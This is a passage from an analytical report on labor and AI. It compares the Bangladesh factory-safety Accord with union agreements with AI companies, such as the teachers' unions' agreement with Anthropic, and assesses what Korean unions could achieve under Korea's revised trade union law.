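The two global federations used this process in 2016 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers complete repairs on time or to help make them affordable. Both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers. The settlements kept the brands' names confidential, which spared both companies public embarrassment.

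### What the inspectors found and the factories repaired

Repairs began slowly, and three years after the collapse the program had fully completed the repair plans for only 2 of 1,667 factories, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*. But this measure is strict, because a factory that has fixed 49 of its 50 hazards still counts as unfinished.

The record looked much better two years later. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that inspectors had found 131,953 high-risk violations in 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of them, or 74 percent, had been corrected. About half of the factories had corrected at least 90 percent of the hazards found in their first inspections. Anner credits the Accord's legal force, the power unions shared in running it, and the rule that brands stop buying from unsafe suppliers.

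These figures cannot show how many repairs would have happened without the Accord. The government and other buyers were also under pressure after Rana Plaza. In a large study, the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project found that improvements in working conditions were strongly associated with brands' participation in the Accord, but said it was hard to isolate the causal effect of any one program because the reforms had left few comparable factories untouched.

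Firmer causal evidence comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival program that Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up without union partners. The economist Laura Boudreau tested stricter enforcement of a law requiring worker-manager safety committees in a randomized experiment in 84 of its factories. Enforcement made the committees more active and slightly improved measures of safety. The experiment supports the idea that buyers can make factories obey rules, but it did not test the Accord's arbitration or union seats.

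The programs also missed many workers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017) estimated that in March 2017 the Accord and the Alliance together covered factories with 3.2 million workers, about 63 percent of those in export garment factories. Many of the others worked for subcontractors with no direct relationship to a foreign brand. Even at a covered factory, in the Accord program, a boiler exploded in July 2017 and killed 13 people. The inspections had not included boilers, and the Accord added them afterward.

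Factory owners, who had not negotiated the Accord, paid for much of the work. Managers interviewed for a study described on LSE Blogs said they had received no loans or other help from the brands, although the brands had committed to making sure money was available. The managers' resentment helps explain why the owners' association and the government appeared to oppose extending the program. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that the foreign programs had improved many factories but were not "panaceas".

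A second Accord followed in 2018, but a legal fight in Bangladesh threatened to close its office there. In 2020 a new national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Factory owners hold a third of its board seats, alongside the brands and the unions, so they now help supervise the inspectors of their own buildings. The brands signed a new international agreement in 2021, which kept binding arbitration and later expanded to Pakistan. A version that took effect in November 2023 runs for three years and was written to renew for three more. Anner's repair figures all come from before the national council took over, so they are not evidence that the present system works equally well.

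### The agreements on four points

The Accord had four features that made its promises hard to ignore: outside inspectors, binding arbitration, a long commitment, and a way for workers to file their own complaints. The table compares the other agreements on these four points. The entries for Anthropic assume that its copy of the Standard matches Microsoft's.

| Agreement | Independent inspection | Binding arbitration | Cost to the company of leaving | Workers' own right to complain |
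|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Yes, with published reports | Yes, enforceable in the company's home courts | High: a five-year commitment with annual fees | Yes, to Accord staff, with protection from retaliation |
| SAG-AFTRA and Replica | None announced | None announced | Loss of new recordings on union terms | Consent and an opt-out from new works |
| AFL-CIO and Microsoft | None | None announced for the AI promises | Some loss of goodwill | Feedback to developers, with no remedy |
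| Building trades and OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta | None announced | None announced | Possible difficulty hiring skilled workers | None announced |
| Anthropic agreement | Certifications and security tests, but no inspection of training | No | Low: 60 days' notice and loss of the seal | A reporting channel, with no remedy |

The Standard's certifications share some of the weakness of the factory audits that the Accord replaced, because a company chooses and pays its certifiers, as brands once chose and paid auditors. Under the Accord, unions had half of the votes on the committee that appointed the chief inspector. The Academy and the company could similarly appoint a technical auditor together, under a clause such as "The auditor may examine the sources of all data used to train each released model, and shall publish a summary of any breach within six weeks." To protect the company's trade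 secrets, the auditor could publish conclusions without describing the datasets.

Microsoft's 2022 neutrality agreement with the CWA provided for expedited arbitration of disputes the two sides could not settle. Anthropic's ordinary terms also send disputes with most school customers to an arbitrator. Neither company can easily argue that arbitration is unworkable, so a union should ask for it by the first renewal.

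The Accord made leaving harder mainly because it committed brands for longer. A brand that grew tired of repairs in the second year still owed three more years of fees and cooperation. Under the Microsoft version of the Standard, a company can leave in the middle of a dispute and avoid most of the checks. A union could discourage early exits by requiring any company that leaves early to pay for an independent audit of its final year.

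The Standard comes closest to the Accord on complaints, though it is still far behind. Principle 8 of the Microsoft agreement requires the company to maintain a clear process for students, educators and families to report bias, accessibility failures or harm. A teacher who finds that a tool gives worse feedback to English learners can therefore report it without going through her principal. But the company receives the complaint and decides how to respond, and the agreement sets no deadline for an answer.

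Garment workers could complain to the Accord's own staff. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds Accord's independent complaint mechanism protects workers* summarizes a study based on complaint records and worker interviews. It found that the system secured repairs, protected complainants from retaliation and upheld workers' right to refuse dangerous work. The International Labor Rights Forum, which wrote the study, had witnessed the signing of the Accord and supported it, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the right to refuse addressed a specific failure at Rana Plaza, where workers who had seen the cracks in the building felt they had to go inside.

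### Where the comparison is weak

The Accord's inspection rights would be less useful to the Academy than they were to garment workers. A building engineer can see that a fire door is missing and return in three months to check that the owner has installed one, but nobody can check a finished AI model for a teacher's lesson plan this way. An auditor would have to work mainly from the AI company's own records, and an employee who wanted to hide a dataset could leave it out of them. Inspection would still catch careless mistakes, which are probably more common than concealment.

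Performers can detect misuse more easily than teachers can. An actor may recognize her own voice in a game she never worked on, and so may her friends. In 2024 two voice actors sued Lovo, an AI voice company, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices. They learned of this partly by hearing what sounded like one of their voices on a podcast. A teacher whose fractions worksheet was used to train Claude couldn't tell in the same way, because Claude could write a good worksheet on fractions without hers.

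Teachers also cannot withhold student data the way actors withhold recordings. The district controls the records, and a teacher who refused to enter them into an approved system could face discipline. She may be free to avoid Claude for Teachers, but others in the district could keep using it. Refusing to supply data is also not a strong threat against a company that has promised not to train on it.

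The companies that signed the Accord also had a kind of power over employers that Anthropic lacks. H&M, as a customer, could tell a factory owner to make repairs or lose its orders, whereas Anthropic is the district's supplier. If a principal used Claude to rate teachers unfairly, Anthropic could warn the district or cut off its access, but it would lose a customer by doing so. Copying the Accord could therefore give a union more control over what Anthropic does with data, but not over what districts do with Claude.

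The timing of the Accord should also make other unions cautious about copying it. Two companies had signed the earlier version, but it stayed inactive until Rana Plaza collapsed and the deaths made refusing to sign very damaging for other brands. Two companies have also signed the Standard. It can take effect without more signatures, but secret misuse of lesson plans would be unlikely to cause the public outrage that brought in the rest of the garment industry.

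## What Korean unions can and cannot take from the agreement

Like the AFT and UFT, Korean unions can draft detailed rules and take them to the company that makes the product. Most would struggle to get a contract like the one with Anthropic, because they have little that an AI company needs. But they have a legal tool that American teachers lack. Since March 2026, Korean law can require a company to bargain with workers it does not employ if it controls their working conditions.

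### Oh Min-gyu's argument

Oh Min-gyu, research director of the Korean labor institute Haebang ("liberation"), analyzed the Anthropic agreement for the news site Pressian on 16 November 2026. Oh emphasizes three choices the unions made. They bargained with the company that supplies the AI, although the school authorities that employ teachers might have been an easier target. They negotiated the conditions for using AI rather than whether to use it. And they wrote the rules themselves instead of asking the company to propose them.

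Oh is most persuasive about drafting. Oh writes that most AI clauses in collective agreements are abstract declarations, and that slogans such as "our data is ours" achieve nothing alone. The agreement names standard file formats such as CSV because a school can't easily move its data to another supplier if the current one can insist on its own format. A Korean union could write clauses this specific whether it was bargaining with a supplier, an employer or a ministry.

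The point about conditions of use is accurate for the contract but not for the AFT's whole campaign, which also sought to keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools. The AFT and UFT were already Anthropic's partners when they bargained with it, and no Korean union is publicly known to have a similar relationship with an AI developer.

Oh concedes that the agreement mainly covers a product for teachers, does not automatically extend to other companies' apps built on Claude, and is not legally a collective agreement. Oh still considers it as binding as a collective agreement, which overstates how easily the Academy could enforce it.

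Oh credits the unions with the agreement, and Oh's argument does not depend on Anthropic being unusually principled. In an essay published two weeks earlier, Oh dismissed the warnings about catastrophic risk in the company's stock-listing documents as a way of attracting investors.

### The complaint at GM Korea

On 19 November a new association of large American companies that use AI, including General Motors and JPMorgan, published an open letter asking policymakers to listen to the businesses "making AI work". Oh replied in an essay of 25 November that workers are the ones who make it work. Call-center agents correct or discard the answers AI suggests to them, and delivery riders find the right entrance when the app's map is wrong.

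GM's Korean subsidiary gives office staff AI tools from Glean, whose software searches a firm's documents and answers questions about them. In the union's newsletter, the office workers' branch complains that managers check how much each employee uses the tools. Oh infers that the company wants the figures for performance reviews, and objects that it made the change without bargaining or consultation.

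An agreement with an AI developer would not solve this problem. Glean uses models from several companies and can swap one for another, so GM Korea's managers could still check the usage figures whatever OpenAI or Anthropic promised the union. The Standard does not solve the problem for American teachers either.

The union has to deal with GM Korea itself. A Korean law on worker participation requires employers with 30 or more workers to consult a joint labor-management council before installing equipment that monitors staff. The union could argue that usage reports count as such equipment, but the employer only has to consult, not get consent. Oh wants companies to disclose how they collect usage data and prompts, and to keep that data out of evaluations and discipline. A hypothetical contract clause could be short: "Managers shall not have access to any individual's AI usage records, and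 the company shall not use such records in evaluation, discipline or pay."

Oh's other example concerns workers employed by GM's suppliers. Since March 2026, GM has been surveying its suppliers around the world, including Korean parts makers, about how automated they are. Each supplier rates itself from 1, for mostly manual work, to 5, for a "smart factory" that adapts using AI and data. Oh argues that if GM can set automation standards for its suppliers, their workers should be able to bargain with GM over jobs, workload and safety.

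### Who counts as an employer under the revised law

Oh bases this demand on Article 2 of Korea's trade union law, as revised by the "Yellow Envelope Act". Since 10 March 2026, the article's definition of an employer has included anyone "in a position to substantially and concretely control and determine the working conditions" of workers, even without an employment contract, according to the English translation by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. They count as an employer only for the conditions they control.

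Lawmakers mainly had subcontracting in mind. A shipyard may decide when a subcontractor's welders work and what equipment they use, while the subcontractor signs their contracts. The welders' union can now ask the shipyard to bargain over schedules and equipment. If the shipyard denies that it is an employer, a labor relations commission decides whether it is.

The labor ministry looks for "structural control", meaning that the main company restricts the subcontractor's choices about staffing, hours, work methods or wages. Asia Business Daily's *Still the Boss Without Paying Wages?* reports that unions complained this reading could narrow employers' responsibility. Managers worried that ordinary safety and quality requirements might make them employers.

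Lee Jun-hee (2026), in *노란봉투법 100일…원하청 교섭 본격화, 노사관계 새 시험대*, reports that 1,161 subcontractors' unions had asked for talks at 439 main-company workplaces by 19 June. Getting companies to bargain has been harder. Lee Seung-yong (2026), in *노란봉투법 100일, 열린 건 교섭장 아닌 법정 문*, describes disputes at Hyundai Motor and the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean that extend to canteen and laundry work, and says companies are holding back because they fear setting a precedent.

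Employers also distrust the commissions. *기업 27.4% "노동위 원하청 판정, 법률지침에 맞게 이뤄져"* (Seol Jae-yoon, 2026) reports an employers' federation survey of 62 companies that had been through such cases. Only 27.4 percent thought the rulings followed the law and the ministry's guidelines, while 40.3 percent thought they did not. The survey covers only employers, so it is better evidence of their frustration than of errors by the commissions.

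The law does not let a union veto AI. In *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, the lawyer Kim Sang-yu (2026) cites ministry guidance of 3 September. Under that guidance, an employer need not bargain over the decision to adopt AI, but it may have to bargain over the effects once its plans make changes to working conditions objectively foreseeable. The possibility of job losses is not enough. If a factory's new AI system means replacing three shifts with two, the union can bargain over the shifts.

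### Whether an AI supplier could be an employer

A Korean labor commission would be very unlikely to treat Anthropic as the employer of a teacher who plans lessons with Claude. The company does not set her hours, workload or class size, and she can ignore Claude's suggestions. A promise not to train models on her lesson plans also has little to do with working conditions in the legal sense.

Software that assigns tasks, sets the pace of work and scores employees comes much closer to the control the law describes. But the business that buys the software usually chooses those settings. Kim therefore warns the main company, not its software supplier, that it may become an employer if its AI system directly determines how a subcontractor's staff work or are evaluated.

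A supplier might qualify if it kept those decisions. Suppose a software supplier schedules agents for forty call centers, allows ten seconds between calls, and does not let clients change the limit. The agents' union could argue that the supplier controls the agents' pace of work. No commission is publicly known to have ruled on such a case. Delivery platforms differ because the company that writes the algorithm also organizes the riders' work.

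GM's survey is probably not enough on its own to make GM an employer, since a parts maker can give itself a 2 and change nothing. The case would be stronger if GM dropped every supplier that scored below 4, because it would then dictate how those factories work. Even then, GM might have to bargain only over the effects, and only once a factory had definite plans to change jobs.

Article 2 is therefore most useful against a company that controls work through AI. It offers little against a company that only develops the model, so a Korean union would need that developer's consent, as the AFT did.

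### Social dialogue without the AI companies

"Social dialogue" is the Korean term for talks between the government, unions and employers over labor policy. In late 2026 the talks were mainly about President Lee Jae-myung's plan for special regional zones for advanced industries. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *메가특구 노동특례 노사정 대화 첫발…주 1~2회 실무협의* that Samsung and SK hynix plan to build four chip plants in the southwest for 800 trillion won, and that the southeast would specialize partly in "physical AI", which runs robots and other machines.

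Kwon Seo-a (2026) reports in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"* that the bill for the zones contains about 320 exceptions to existing regulations. Unions object to the proposals that would exempt research staff from working-hour limits and let employers keep people on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two.

In September, both national confederations, the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU) and the more militant Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), joined talks on these exceptions. They had not sat in three-way talks together since 2020. The Korea Enterprises Federation and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry represent employers, and several ministries take part.

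Oh asks who is missing from Korea's social dialogue. No AI developer appears on the published lists of participants. Choi Yong-rak (2026) describes the agenda in *'주 52시간 예외', '비정규직 규제 완화' 초광역특구법 노사정 논의 본격화*. It covers the special zones' goals, safety and hours, types of employment, and labor relations, but has no separate item on AI at work. The unions could raise workplace monitoring under safety or labor relations, but these talks would not produce a promise from OpenAI about training data.

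Both confederations demanded in October that the government withdraw the labor exceptions, but they differ over joining permanent talks. The FKTU sits on the standing Economic, Social and Labor Council. The KCTU left the council's predecessor in 1999, and its members still disagree about returning. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, three-way talks made layoffs easier and agency work legal, as Choi (2026) recounts in *정부 '노동개악'에 민주노총 '반발'…무한루프 빠진 사회적 대화, 이번엔 다를까*. In return, teachers won the right to form unions, though they still have no right to strike.

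On 7 October the KCTU's leaders asked delegates to approve joining the council if the government accepted three conditions, including decisions by consensus. Walkouts left the meeting about 90 delegates short of its quorum of 787, according to *민주노총 경사노위 참여 논의, 정족수 미달로 무산* (Lee Kkot-mam, 2026). Opponents wanted more discussion among members and feared that the government and employers would outvote them. Supporters replied that no single employer could settle issues such as industrial change.

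The dispute carried over into the KCTU's leadership election. The incumbent, Yang Kyung-soo, who favors social bargaining, won 36.18 percent in the first round, against 31.67 percent for Um Gil-yong, who campaigned for a confederation that fights. Choi (2026) calls social dialogue the biggest issue of the race in *민주노총 위원장 결선, 엄길용 vs 양경수…최대 쟁점은 '사회적 대화'*. So Jin-young (2026) reports in *민주노총, 10일까지 차기 위원장 결선 투표* that the run-off is from 6 to 10 December and could affect the zone talks.

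A Korean union can approach an AI company without waiting for the result, since a vendor agreement is a private contract and does not require a seat on a council. The agreement would also fill a smaller legal gap than the AFT's did. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on companies whose AI evaluates students or screens job applicants. Korea's general privacy law protects teachers as well as students, and lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

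### Teachers' unions and the AI textbooks

Korean teachers have already changed the course of a national AI program through politics. In 2023 the education ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to adjust exercises to each student, with plans to introduce them in March 2025 in mathematics, English and computing, starting with certain grades. The two largest teachers' unions, one from each confederation, opposed compulsory adoption. Teachers and parents worried about screen time, student data and the speed of the rollout.

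In December 2024 the National Assembly voted to reclassify the textbooks as supplementary materials, which schools would not have to buy. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, but the ministry made adoption voluntary for that year, and only about a third of schools signed up. After a change of government, the assembly passed a similar law on 4 August 2025. The number of schools using them roughly halved by the autumn term.

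The unions were part of a broader coalition, and the law would probably not have passed without the change of government. Still, it went further than a vendor agreement could have. A contract with one publisher might have restricted its use of student data, but it could not have freed every school from having to adopt the product. However, the reclassification did not give teachers who still use these products any new rights over their lesson materials.

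### The Hyundai union and humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group showed a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The company plans to use the robots to sort parts from 2028 and to assemble cars from 2030, beginning at its factory in the American state of Georgia. On 22 January the Hyundai union in Korea declared that not one robot could enter its workplaces without an agreement between labor and management.

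President Lee answered at the end of the month by comparing the union's position to machine-breaking during the industrial revolution and telling workers to adapt quickly. It is unconfirmed whether Hyundai and the union have since agreed on terms for the robots. The union starts from a strong position because its contract has long required Hyundai to bring before a joint committee new technology that affects jobs.

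On television in February, the KCTU's Yang called car workers' skills an asset that robots need to learn from. He said workers who teach the robots should share in the resulting wealth through talks between unions, companies and the government. Hong Myung-kyo, an activist with the group Platform C, rejects this approach. In *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!* (Hong, 2026), he writes that workers who sell their know-how as training data are selling the raw material for their own replacements. He wants unions to be able to refuse a technology altogether, limit data collection and require workers' consent before a company introduces an algorithm.

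Hong's column appeared a month before Oh's analysis and does not discuss the Anthropic agreement, but it conflicts with Oh's praise for bargaining over conditions of use. If a union negotiates only how its employer will use AI, it gives up the question Hong cares about most. His criticism applies only partly to the Standard, which forbids training on teachers' work instead of setting a price for it. But the Standard does not let a teacher refuse to use AI when her employer requires it.

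The Hyundai union can realistically threaten refusal because it can stop production. The threat is much weaker from Korean teachers, who cannot legally strike, or from call-center workers whose employer could lose its contract. Oh's approach may be the only one available to them, although the textbook campaign shows that refusal can sometimes succeed through a political coalition too.

Park Sang-man, the leader of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, to which the Hyundai union belongs, takes a position between the two. He does not oppose new technology but wants workers included in discussions when companies introduce AI, according to The Korea Times' *Getting the AI-labor balance right*.

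### Disagreement among American unions

Not all American unions regard partnership with AI companies as a model. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that leaders of several large unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 to attack "AI oligarchs". Jon Schleuss, who leads the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that the only meaningful limits on workplace AI come from the bargaining table, by which he meant bargaining with employers. That leaves out the nearly 90 percent of American workers who have no union.

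The St. Paul teachers' contract shows that the employer still matters, because an AI company cannot promise on a district's behalf that AI will not lead to job cuts. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* reports that the local sought protection after the district's human resources director said she could not make that promise.

In September 2025, two UFT chapter leaders complained in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* that the AFT had launched the Academy with little input from ordinary members (DeAngelis, 2025). KCTU delegates made much the same complaint about social dialogue a year later. Korean union leaders who announced a deal with an AI company before consulting members could expect similar opposition.

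### Conditions for copying the approach

Four conditions helped the American teachers. A union that covers most of an occupation can speak for the people who will use the product. When there are many buyers, one agreement with the supplier saves the union from negotiating with each buyer. A product made for that occupation gives the agreement a clear scope. Finally, the supplier has little reason to sign unless it values the union's endorsement.

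| Condition | Korean teachers | Call-center workers | Car workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union covers the occupation | Partly, through rival unions | No, membership is scattered | Largely, at the big carmakers |
| Many buyers | Yes, especially since schools can choose | Yes | No, a few manufacturers |
| Product made for the occupation | Yes, AI textbooks and lesson tools | Yes, call-handling software | Partly, robots for factory tasks |
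| Supplier values endorsement | Probably, if it needs to win back schools | Rarely | Very little |

Korean teachers come closest, but the textbook publishers are a more promising target for them than Anthropic. Claude for Teachers is only for educators in the United States, so Korean schools have no equivalent product for the terms to cover. The publishers expected a national market with compulsory adoption but now have to persuade schools one at a time, so teachers' approval matters more to them than it did before.

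The two main teachers' unions could draft a common standard and offer it to every publisher. They would have to decide whether to endorse products they had campaigned against, but they could certify a publisher's data terms without recommending its textbook. They should also ask for rights that the American unions did not get, such as letting teachers export their own materials when they change schools. Rules on grading or workload would still have to come from the education ministry or the regional education offices, with which public school teachers bargain.

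For call-center workers, the software supplier is usually the wrong company to approach. Banks and telecom companies often buy AI systems to reduce staff costs, so a union's endorsement would do little to help the supplier sell them. The banks have much more power over these jobs than the supplier does. In late 2023, about 240 outsourced agents serving KB Kookmin Bank learned they would lose their jobs after the bank reduced its number of contractors, citing AI's growing role in handling calls. They kept their jobs after public protests.

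A call-center union could now use Article 2 to seek talks with the bank directly. It would need evidence of the bank's control, such as software settings that fix the length of breaks or automatic scores that determine bonuses. The bank might still dispute that it is an employer, so the union should keep screenshots, written instructions and records of any changes the bank ordered.

Car workers have the least reason to copy the AFT. Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes its robots, and the union can already bargain with Hyundai and strike. Google DeepMind is working with Boston Dynamics on the AI for the Atlas robot, but a promise from DeepMind about data would not decide how many people Hyundai employs. Workers at small parts makers are in a weaker position, because their employer may be automating to satisfy a customer. They could use Article 2 to seek talks with that customer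 if it required a particular level of automation as a condition of its orders.
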